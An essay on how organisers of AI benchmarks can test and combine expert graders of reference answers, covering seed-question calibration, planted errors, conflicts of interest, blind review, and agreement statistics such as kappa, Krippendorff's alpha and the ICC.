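Bob is badly overconfident. Six of the ten true values fall outside his ranges, when only about one should, and the narrowness of his ranges can't make up for that. Carol's ranges are just as narrow but contain eight of the ten, so she gets about as much weight as Alice.

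Small differences in calibration mean very little with so few questions. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose bin counts match Alice's and Carol's and whose answers differed only in four middle values. The expert with the lower score got those four exactly right, but the scoring rule happens to count an exact hit in the lower of the two middle bins. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any calibration score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that about three quarters of 530 experts scored below 0.05.

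### Does performance on seed questions carry over?

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions is useful only if the experts who do better on those questions also do better on others. To test this, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, set the weights on half of the seed questions and tested them on the other half. Performance weighting did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

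*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) uses a coin example to show that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is unfair to them. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If you remove one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of 32%. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so the method always shifts weight towards whoever did worse on the removed question.

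Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis, because they produced more informative forecasts. On the test questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad.

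Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts with no consistent ability. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies. If luck explained the differences, this should have happened in only two or three.

Cooke helped produce most of these favourable results, and Colson and Cooke themselves report that other researchers' tests reached conflicting conclusions. Still, I think the shuffling result is hard to explain away.

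 The differences between experts seem to be real, at least within one set of seed questions.

It is much less clear whether these results extend to other kinds of questions. Organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so nearly all of these tests compare performance on some seed questions with performance on others. Cooke and colleagues concede that the results might not extend to the questions of interest if something specific to the seed questions caused the differences in performance. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect good performance on one type of task to transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

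They recommend seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones and from the same field, or a neighbouring one if necessary. For example, one group of organisers needed to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster, but the combination was too new for any data to exist. They tested their experts with questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more, and warn against questions that only test memory.

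Grading reference answers means judging other people's work, so the seed questions should be answers to grade. In AI safety, organisers could use old predictions about AI systems' behaviour that experiments have since tested, and show graders only the arguments available at the time. Even eminent graders should take such a test, because unaided experts in one trial got only 60.8% on hidden claims with known answers. In pure philosophy, organisers can use arguments with a generally accepted flaw, but these are the easier cases to judge.

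### Testing graders without right answers

When organisers have no suitable seed questions, they can still check whether a grader gives different scores to different answers and similar scores to the same answer on different days. Weiss and Shanteau combined these two properties in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, which they introduced in *Empirical assessment of expertise*:

ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

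A simple version divides the variance of a grader's average scores for different answers by the average variance of the grader's repeated scores for each answer. (Variance here is the average squared distance from the mean.) Suppose three graders each score four answers twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. Answer A is the worst and D the best, but the organisers don't know that.

| Grader | A | B | C | D | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
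|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Erin | 8, 9 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 5 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Frank | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 5, 8 | 7, 10 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.2 |

Erin has the order exactly backwards but gets the same ratio as Dan. Frank's average scores are as good as Dan's, but he ranks far below Erin because his scores vary more from day to day.

The ratio doesn't reward a grader for giving every answer a 5, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate between answers. *Criteria for performance evaluation* points out that it is easy to improve either consistency or discrimination by making the other worse, and argues that having both requires accurate evaluation. Erin is a counterexample if "accurate" means correct, since a grader can measure the wrong thing very precisely.

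The evidence from real experts is mixed. Weiss and Shanteau reported two studies in which the ratio distinguished experts from nonexperts. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and the ratio had no relationship with flight experience.

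The ratio seems most useful for finding graders like Frank, whose scores organisers should either average over several attempts or not use. Repeat gradings should be weeks apart and mixed in with other answers, because graders who remember their first score will look more consistent than they are.

### Near and exact expertise

Organisers often have to choose between someone who knows the general field and one of the few people who work on the exact question. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared these two levels of expertise in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using long, AI-written reports on computer science questions. In the *near-expert* condition, four experts each picked five existing questions in or near their field and graded reports on them. In the *deep-expert* condition, the same four and one more each wrote five new questions about a topic they knew intimately, often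 from their own research, and graded the reports answering them.

An AI judge graded the same reports. Its overall preferences matched those of the near-experts in 65.0% of comparisons and those of the deep experts in 57.3%. On whether claims had enough support from their citations, it agreed with the near-experts 63.3% of the time and with the deep experts 53.3%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature have more specific expectations about the support a claim needs. On whether passages were relevant to the question, however, the AI agreed more often with the deep experts (54.7%) than with the near-experts (43.3%).

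Hwang and colleagues then showed the experts 151 passages whose relevance the experts and the AI had judged differently, along with the AI's reasons where available. Near-experts and deep experts each insisted on their own judgement only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts were significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

This doesn't establish that the deep experts were right more often, because nobody knew the right grades. The two conditions also used different questions, and people who write their own question may expect a particular answer to it. With five graders, one unusual person could change the results a lot. But near-experts deferred readily, which is a good reason to make graders record their scores before they see anyone else's reasoning, including an AI's. Organisers can also copy the sorting step by having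 candidates mark each question as within, near or outside their expertise, instead of assuming that a computer scientist can grade anything in computer science.

### Planted errors

Organisers can also test whether graders notice a mistake deliberately put into an answer. Farrow and colleagues did this to test checklists, and the same method works for people. The organisers take an answer they consider sound, change one thing that matters, and have another expert confirm that the change makes the answer worse. Then they give the original to some graders and the altered version to others, since anyone who saw both could find the error by comparing them.

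The error should be of a kind that graders need to catch in real answers. In a medical answer, it could be a wrong dose or a missing warning. In a philosophical argument, the organisers could change the meaning of a key word halfway through, or replace a premise with a weaker one that no longer supports the conclusion. Catching a spelling mistake or an obvious absurdity only shows that the grader read the text.

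Organisers need to count false alarms as well as hits. Suppose one grader flags an error in nine of ten altered answers and in seven of ten originals, while another flags seven altered answers and one original. The first grader catches more errors but objects to most answers, altered or not, so the second is probably the better judge. Organisers should also compare the scores that a grader gives to altered and unaltered answers, because someone may spot a fatal error, mention it in a comment and still give the answer a high mark.

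Some apparent false alarms will be real errors, because the organisers can't be certain that the original answer was sound. They should read the grader's explanation before counting an alarm as the grader's mistake. They should also tell graders in advance that some answers contain planted errors, without saying which, and remove those answers before anyone uses them as references.

The main limitation is that people can only plant errors they recognise as errors. Organisers testing ulcer specialists in 1950 would not have planted the claim that bacteria play no role, because they would have believed it themselves.

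### Conflicts of interest in small fields

Even a grader who passes these tests may have a reason to favour a particular answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Bias probably explains some of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs.

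Few graders of reference answers have that much money at stake. More often, the grader is the author's friend, former student or rival, or expects the author to review the grader's work next year. They may also belong to the author's school of thought and sincerely find its arguments more convincing than other people do.

Goldman shows why agreement within a school can be worthless as extra evidence. Suppose half the answers are good, and Ana approves 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Her approval raises the chance that an answer is good from 50% to 67%. If Ben also approves it, and he judges independently and is as reliable as Ana, the chance rises to 80%. But if he is her student and goes along with 90% of her approvals, whether the answer is good or bad, the chance stays at 67%. It also stays at 67% if he goes along with only 40% of her approvals, as long as he is no more likely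 to do so when she is right.

A second grader's approval counts as further evidence if that grader might have caught a mistake the first one missed, perhaps by considering objections the first had not thought of. So organisers should ask graders how they reached their view and whether they had already discussed the answer with anyone. Approval from two graders who approached the question differently is stronger evidence than approval from two in the same research group.

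In a field of six people, excluding everyone with a connection to the author may leave nobody to grade the answer. Hiding the author's name helps a little, but colleagues will often recognise the ideas. A better option is to have both a sympathiser and a rival grade the answer, and to give the most weight to a high score from the rival or a serious flaw found by the sympathiser, since loyalty or rivalry is unlikely to explain either. Organisers can also add a grader from a neighbouring field, who will have fewer ties but may be too willing to defer.

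None of this helps much against a bias that the whole field shares. Goldman gives the example of a research community that habitually exaggerates the strength of its evidence to attract funding, a bias that outsiders will find hard to detect.

Finally, authors should not choose their own graders, the way OpenAI did for its Yang–Mills proof, unless there is an independent check as strong as Lean's.

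## Running the review

Even good graders can give misleading grades if they know, before judging an answer, that a famous professor wrote it or that two colleagues gave it full marks. They may defer to the professor or the colleagues instead of assessing the answer itself. Organisers can reduce this by fixing the order of work in advance. They screen the question, have each grader score the answer alone and write down reasons, let the author reply and revise, and only then decide whether to approve the reference.

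Most of these steps come from academic peer review, in which a journal asks other researchers whether it should publish a paper. Organisers should know what peer review was for before they copy it.

### The purpose of peer review

The expectation that peer review certifies papers as correct is fairly recent. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* (Horbach and Halffman, 2018) reports that learned societies began to have members comment on manuscripts in the nineteenth century, and hardly intended this as a way to keep papers out. *The state of the art in peer review* adds that the comments mostly helped authors remove obvious flaws and gaps in their reasoning. Journals generally started sending papers to outside reviewers only after the Second World War, and *Nature* did not adopt such a system until 1973. By then editors had more submissions than they could print, on topics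 they were less and less able to judge themselves, so they needed help choosing.

Choosing what to print is much easier than establishing what is true. *The reproducibility crisis in the age of digital medicine* recounts that the French Academy once tried having committees repeat the experiments in submitted papers, but abandoned the costly project. The Royal Society in London decided not to copy it and disclaimed liability for the "certainty of the facts" in its journal.

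Reviewers also miss many errors they could find just by reading. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

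In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in 2,500 papers that had already passed review at two leading AI conferences and a journal. They used a checker built on the AI model GPT-5 and counted only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. They examined 316 of these by hand and found that 263 were real. Most were minor, but depending on the venue, 24–36% of papers had at least one that the checker classed as potentially substantive. The true numbers may well be higher, because the checker found only 60% of the mistakes they planted in other papers.

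When a reference answer passes review, we learn that a few competent people read it and didn't find a sufficient reason to reject it. That is useful, but much weaker than knowing the answer is correct. Mistakes also do more damage in a reference answer than in a published paper, because graders may apply the reference to thousands of answers without questioning it, whereas researchers can argue with a paper.

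### Screening the question

Organisers should start with the question, because careful grading can't make up for a question that each grader interprets differently. Someone other than the question's author should check that it makes clear who the answer is for and what the expert writing it may assume. Reviewers can still miss gaps. In GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of professionals with AI models, every task went through several human reviews, yet the experts who later did the grading called about 8% of the tasks underspecified.

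AI developers often add a filter of their own and drop the questions that current models answer well. This keeps a test difficult, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose that the reference is wrong for ten of 100 questions, and that a good model matches 80% of the correct references and none of the wrong ones. If the developers drop every question on which the model matched the reference, they keep 18 questions with a correct reference and all ten with a wrong one. The share of wrong references rises from 10% to 36%. Anyone who uses such a filter should check the references again afterwards.

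They can also run AI checkers over the reference answer before they pay any experts to read it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93, so it helps to use more than one. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper, so it seems sensible to ask human graders explicitly what is missing from an answer. Litvak did not measure false alarms, though, and the combined list of complaints from several systems could be long and mostly wrong.

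### Grading independently

Hiding the author's name is the easiest precaution. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. The experiment used a single paper, but these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because reviewers submitted 534 reports, according to *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, a summary for a congress on peer review.

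A laureate's name is some evidence that a paper is good, so one could defend the reviewers for taking it into account. But organisers have usually considered the author's reputation already when choosing the author. If the graders consider it too, it counts twice, and the grades measure the answer's quality less well.

Hiding authors' names will not make graders agree with each other. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) summarises a field study by Tim Pleskac and colleagues, who compared reviews with and without authors' names for submissions to a conference on judgement and decision making. Anonymity narrowed the gap for submissions whose first author was Asian, while women and people early in their careers got slightly lower scores. It made very little difference to reliability or validity, and differences between individual reviewers were by far the biggest effect. Pleskac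 and colleagues still recommended anonymous review.

The case for hiding other graders' scores is stronger. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had faculty members at seven US medical schools score research proposals, then showed 247 of them artificial scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. These reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time, although the artificial scores contained no information about the proposals. They lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. If graders of reference answers behave the same way, an unusual answer that one grader loves and another hates will tend to get a low score. Very highly cited reviewers also changed their scores less often than others, so showing graders each other's scores gives eminent graders extra influence.

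Discussion seems to do less harm once everyone has submitted a score. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) tested whether reviewers for ICML, a machine-learning conference, followed whoever opened the discussion of a paper, and found no evidence that they did. Reviewers moved towards the average of their initial scores, and that average hardly changed. Organisers should keep the initial scores as well as the final ones, because the final scores will show more agreement than there was at the start.

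The most demanding precaution is to have graders answer the question themselves before they read the reference. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested something similar with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw an AI system's answers with the X-ray, while others recorded their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. They took about as long as the others.

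Participants who saw the AI's answers at the start did marginally better than the others, because the AI was more accurate than the participants. (Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of 10–13 other radiologists had reported it, so "accurate" here means agreeing with an expert majority.) But a grader's job is to assess the reference answer. If the reference is usually better than what the grader would have written, a grader who defers to it will end up with better opinions, while the organisers will learn nothing about whether this particular reference is any good.

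### Reasons, replies and revision

Graders should write down their reasons when they submit their first score, before they see anyone else's. Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, recommend this for journals as part of the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). The experts first judge alone, then discuss their reasons without knowing who gave which judgement, and then judge again. A formula combines the final judgements, so the experts don't have to agree.

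IDEA also asks experts for a range around their best estimate. A grader who gives an answer 0.6 with a range of 0.2 to 0.9 is reporting much more uncertainty than one whose range is 0.55 to 0.65. Marcoci and colleagues have used the protocol for questions in conservation and intelligence analysis, and to predict which research findings will replicate. They admit that its benefits for peer review are still an open empirical question, and that numerical scores can look more precise than they are.

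The reasons then go to the author, who may be able to show that an objection rests on a misreading. Academics often complain that reviewers ignore such replies. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) tested one possible cause, that reviewers stick to their first impression, in a randomised trial with 108 researchers. One group reviewed a flawed version of a paper and could revise their scores after a correction, while the other group saw only the correct version. The first group's revised scores were practically the same as the second group's scores, so the trial found no significant evidence of this effect.

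This is encouraging, although a trial of this size could miss a small effect, and the flaw was one that a correction could fix. The author of a philosophical argument can rarely offer such a clear correction. More often, the author says the grader has missed the point, and the grader has to decide whether the objection was mistaken or the text was unclear. If a reply persuades the grader, its content should usually go into the reference, since later readers won't see the correspondence.

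A revision can fix one problem and create another. The original graders should check whether the revision answers their objections, but they know what the author was trying to say and may read it into the new text. So it also helps to have someone who has not seen the earlier version read the whole revised answer.

Someone other than the author should give final approval. That person can approve the reference, approve it with a note that one grader still objects, send it back, or drop the question. Requiring unanimity, as some organisers do, gives graders a reason to drop an objection just to finish the job. If they do, the record will show agreement that doesn't exist.

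### GDPval's review and its blind comparisons

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks at least three human reviews, and five on average. AI models first screened the submissions for problems such as missing files, and the experts treated the results as suggestions. A generalist then checked that the task met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that it resembled real work and that a colleague could do it with the materials provided. A third expert gave the author feedback until the task met the required standard.

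Most reviewers came from the same pool as the task writers. OpenAI's researchers initially read all the tasks themselves and promoted the experts who consistently wrote good ones. This is a sensible way to find careful people, but it also favors those who share the researchers' idea of a good task.

These reviews seem to have concentrated on whether the task was realistic and clear. They could not show that the task author's own work was the best answer, and for the 220 tasks in the public set, Patwardhan and colleagues did not assume that it was. Experts compared this work blind with work by AI models. Grading a task for the first time took them 109 minutes on average, while doing the task took nearly seven hours.

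Removing the labels did not fully hide who had done the work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and that xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Organisers could edit out such clues, but this might change the quality that graders are supposed to judge.

An automated grader based on GPT-5 had 66% agreement with the human graders, not far below the 71% among the humans themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each judgement as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a grader who declares a tie agrees 50% with one who picks a winner.

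Both figures are less impressive than they look, because two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. The human graders exceeded that rate by 21 percentage points and the automated grader by 16, about three quarters of the humans' margin. The automated grader also did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

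In a follow-up, other experts looked at a sample of cases in which the human's work had beaten GPT-5's. In 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better. One expert's blind comparison is therefore weak evidence about which of two answers should be the reference.

### FrontierScience's reviews of open-ended tasks

In GDPval, graders could compare two finished pieces of work. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, is meant to score a model's answer to a research problem without a human grader, so the reviewers had to approve a rubric in advance. The benchmark has a set of olympiad problems with short answers and a set of open-ended research tasks. For the research set, 45 scientists wrote problems that would take at least three to five hours to solve, each with a full solution and a ten-point rubric.

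Wang and colleagues required at least one independent review for each olympiad problem. They required at least two for each research task because the questions were open-ended and rubrics are less precise than a single correct number. The reviewers read the question, the rubric and the author's solution. If a reviewer and the author disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or discard the question. Experts in the field then reviewed the whole collection again and chose 60 of more than 200 research tasks for the public set. Wang and colleagues kept the others private.

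The reviewers could check whether the author's solution worked, but because they did not have to solve the problems themselves, they were less likely to notice that a different solution would work too. One chemistry task is to identify the synthetic method that makes a certain modification of a dye molecule possible, and the rubric gives a point for describing one particular process. That may well be the only good answer, but it is hard for a reviewer who has just read the author's solution to tell.

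A *human baseline*, the score that qualified people get on the tasks, would help here, but Wang and colleagues did not collect one. The best model they tested passed 25% of the research tasks, scoring at least seven of the ten points on each. If independent scientists passed 90%, this would show that the model was weak. If they also passed only 25%, the rubrics would probably require whatever their author happened to think of.

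### Answering without seeing the reference

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about reading scientific images such as cell counts and maps of DNA, comes closest to having graders answer first. One expert writes a question and a short reference answer. A second expert, and often a third, then answers the question without seeing the reference. Answering took 16 minutes on average, including written justifications. Another reviewer checks the question, compares the answers and decides whether to accept a range of values. Lau and colleagues kept a task only if the independent answers matched the reference or the experts later reached a consensus. They contrast this with Humanity's Last Exam, where an audit found many untrustworthy answers.

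When the answer is short and specific, a match between two people's answers is strong evidence that they are correct. One question in VIALS asks for the difference between two cell yields, and the reference answer is 989 cells per 100,000 events. Two people who misread the plots in different ways would be unlikely to both get 989.

Agreement between independent experts can be strong evidence that their answer is right. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over ten values. They both give the right answer in 64% of cases and the same wrong answer in only 0.4%, so when they match, they are right 99% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, they both give it in 4% of cases, so when they match, they are right 94% of the time. The 99% and 94% figures are too high if the experts learned the same mistake from the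 same teachers.

This method fails for long, open-ended answers. It is expensive, because an expert who needs two hours to grade a GDPval task might need seven to do it. Even with unlimited money, organisers would struggle to interpret the results. If two experts each write 3,000 words on whether an AI model could be conscious, their essays will differ, but the difference won't show that either is wrong. They may also reach the same conclusion through different arguments, one of which is bad. Somebody has to judge whether the essays agree on what matters, and that requires the same kind of expert judgement the organisers were trying to check.

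Organisers can still get part of the benefit by asking less of the graders. Before reading the reference, each grader could spend fifteen minutes writing down a conclusion, a probability if the question allows one, and the two or three considerations any good answer should discuss. If all the graders independently list a consideration that the reference leaves out, the author has probably missed something. This helps catch omissions, which the AI reviewers in Litvak's test had the most trouble finding.

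### Keeping only the questions on which experts agree

Both VIALS and FrontierScience drop questions on which the experts can't reach a consensus. This removes many ambiguous questions and wrong references, but also some hard questions. Suppose a collection has 70 easy questions, which each expert gets right 95% of the time, and 30 hard ones, which each expert gets right half the time. If the organisers keep only the questions that the author and a second expert both get right, about 63 easy questions and seven or eight hard ones remain, so the share of hard questions falls from 30% to 11%.

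Lau and colleagues say that scientists with the relevant expertise find their tasks straightforward, but acknowledge that many interpretations in professional research are much less so because of ambiguity and noise. Choosing straightforward tasks is reasonable for a test of whether AI models can do routine work. It would defeat the purpose of a collection of reference answers to novel questions, because experts are likely to disagree about the most interesting questions.

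Requiring consensus also filters out unpopular correct answers. If one expert in five knows about a decisive new result, that expert's reference answer will fail the test, and one that repeats the conventional mistake may pass. Organisers should at least keep and count the discarded questions so that users know how much of the field the collection leaves out.

### What a review costs

To take an example with invented figures, suppose an organiser has 100 reference answers and pays three graders $100 an hour to spend an hour each on every answer, which costs $30,000. If the graders disagree seriously about 30 of the answers, spending one more hour in total on each of those adds $3,000. The review then costs $33,000, or $330 per reference answer, not counting the author's time.

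The total depends most on the assumption that each grading takes one hour. If each took 109 minutes, as first-time gradings did in GDPval, the total would rise to $57,500. Having another expert answer every question before seeing the reference would cost about $2,700 if each question took 16 minutes, as in VIALS. If each took four hours, as a FrontierScience research task might, it would cost $40,000, more than the rest of the review.

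Using two graders instead of three would save $10,000. In the experiment with planted errors, the average reviewer found about a third of the major ones. If graders of reference answers did equally well and their misses were independent, two graders would both miss 44% of major errors, and three would all miss 30%. The third grader would probably help less than this suggests, because errors that two people miss tend to be hard to spot.

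The extra hour on disputed answers is probably worth paying for. Without it, the organiser would have to drop the 30 disputed references, leaving 70 for $30,000, or about $430 each. Spending another $3,000 lowers the cost per usable reference if it makes at least eight of the 30 usable, and those will often be the answers to the hardest questions.

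## Measuring how far graders agree

After graders submit their first scores, organisers can calculate how far the graders agree. This helps them decide how much to trust a single grade and how many graders each answer needs. But organisers can measure agreement in several ways, and the same grades can show very high agreement on one measure and very low agreement on another.

### Percent agreement and kappa

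*Percent agreement* is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. When graders give scores, researchers often count near misses as agreement too. *Assessing Writing Constructs* (2017), a study of how consistently readers score writing, used both absolute and adjacent percentages. Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it makes graders look more consistent than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two graders who each accept 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time.

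Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders review the same 100 answers. Both accept 90 of them, and each rejects five that the other accepts, so they agree on 90%. Since each accepts 95% and rejects 5%, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance.

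The two graders' kappa of −0.05 is weak evidence about their ability to recognise bad answers. It is low because they never rejected the same answer, but each rejected only five of the 100. If all 100 answers were good, each grader was right about 95 of them. If ten were bad and each grader caught a different five, each was still right about 95, and together they caught every bad answer. Kappa is the same in both cases.

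A few more joint rejections change the result completely. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example in the second row below.

| Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Jarmak also points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, but their kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

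Organisers should publish the counts along with kappa, and test graders on a set that contains plenty of bad answers, adding some deliberately if necessary. They should also measure agreement on each verdict separately. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a study of grant applications, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether the poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. The second figure matters more to someone choosing reference answers, and an overall percentage would not show it.

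### Ordered grades and larger panels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If the grades have an order, such as "wrong", "partly correct" and "correct", organisers can instead use *weighted kappa*, which penalises larger disagreements more. The common quadratic version squares the distance between grades, so a disagreement between "wrong" and "correct" counts four times as much as one between "wrong" and "partly correct".

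Both versions of kappa compare two graders who have judged the same answers. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of graders, with categories or scores, and when each grader has read only some of the answers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, count an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable and one of at least 0.67 as tentative. These cut-offs are conventions, and whether an alpha of 0.7 is good enough depends on what happens to an answer that gets the wrong grade.

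### The ICC, worked through for four answers

According to *Peer Review of Grant Applications* (Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues, 2011), the usual measure of agreement for scores on a continuous scale is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from the graders and from noise.

Suppose graders A, B and C score four answers from 0 to 10.

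| Answer | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Each score is the overall average, which is 6, plus an amount for the answer, an amount for the grader's generosity, and a remainder. For example, answer 2 is average and grader C is average, so we would expect C to give it a 6. C gave it an 8, which leaves a remainder of 2.

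To find out how much each part contributes, add up the squares:

- **Answers.** Their averages differ from 6 by 1, 0, 1 and −2. The squares add up to 6, and each average covers three scores, which makes 18.
- **Graders.** Their averages differ from 6 by 1, −1 and 0. The squares add up to 2, and each average covers four scores, which makes 8.
- **Remainders.** These are all zero for answers 1 and 4. They are −1, −1 and 2 for answer 2, and 1, 1 and −2 for answer 3. The squares add up to 12.

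Next, we divide each total by the number of values that are free to vary, which is 3 for the answers, 2 for the graders and 3 × 2 = 6 for the remainders. This gives 6, 4 and 2.

The last figure, 2, is the variance of the remainders. The other two also contain some of this noise, because it shifts the averages for answers and graders too. Subtracting it, and dividing by the number of scores behind each average, gives the other variances:

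- answers: (6 − 2) / 3 = 1.33
- graders: (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5

The ICC for a single grader is the answers' share of the total:

1.33 / (1.33 + 0.5 + 2) = 0.35

So only about a third of the variation in single scores reflects differences between the answers. Averaging three graders divides the other two variances by three:

1.33 / (1.33 + 2.5/3) = 0.62

By the same formula, organisers would need six graders to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. This assumes that the extra graders are as good as these three and make independent errors.

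If the same three graders score every answer, a harsh grader lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. Organisers who only want a ranking can therefore leave the graders' variance of 0.5 out of the calculation, which raises the ICC to 0.40 for one grader and 0.67 for three.

The other measures give quite different results for this table. No two graders gave an answer the same score, so exact agreement is 0%. Yet A and B rank the answers identically, since A always scores exactly two points higher. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.28. The squared difference averages 5 between two scores for the same answer and 6.9 between any two scores in the table, and 1 − 5/6.9 = 0.28. Alpha and the ICC need not match because they treat gaps in graders' severity differently.

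All the remainders come from answers 2 and 3, where C disagrees with the other two graders about which answer is better. The ICC doesn't show this, and nothing in the table shows whether C is wrong or noticed something the others missed. Four answers are also far too few for a real study. If the answers were all equally good, differences this large between their averages would still occur more than one time in ten.

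### What disagreement proves about error

None of these statistics uses the right answers, but disagreement still reveals some error. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) starts from the fact that two experts who give different answers on a test cannot both be completely right, whereas two who agree on every answer could have all, some or none of them right.

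Disagreement between graders gives us a lower limit on their error. Suppose two graders judge *N* items, each with exactly one right verdict, and disagree on a share *d* of them.

1. On each disputed item, at least one grader is wrong, because two different verdicts can't both be the right one.
2. There are *dN* disputed items, so the graders make at least *dN* errors between them.
3. Their two error rates therefore add up to at least *d*, and the average of the two is at least *d*/2.

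If two graders differ on 30% of items, their average error rate is at least 15%. One grader could be perfect and the other wrong on 30% of items.

The same argument works for scores. If an answer has exactly one right score and two graders score it two points apart, their errors add up to at least two points, so their average error is at least one point.

The average error rate has no matching upper limit, because graders who agree may both be wrong. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one grader is wrong on each disputed item, so the average error rate can be anything from *d*/2 to 1 − *d*/2. That range is 5% to 95% for graders who agree on 90% of items, and 0% to 100% for graders who agree on everything. More agreement allows for a lower error rate, but showing that the rate is likely to be low takes other evidence, such as the graders' results on seed questions.

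More agreement isn't always an improvement. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that if some errors are inevitable, it may be better for graders to make different ones, because a shared error could make a conference reject the same kind of paper every time.

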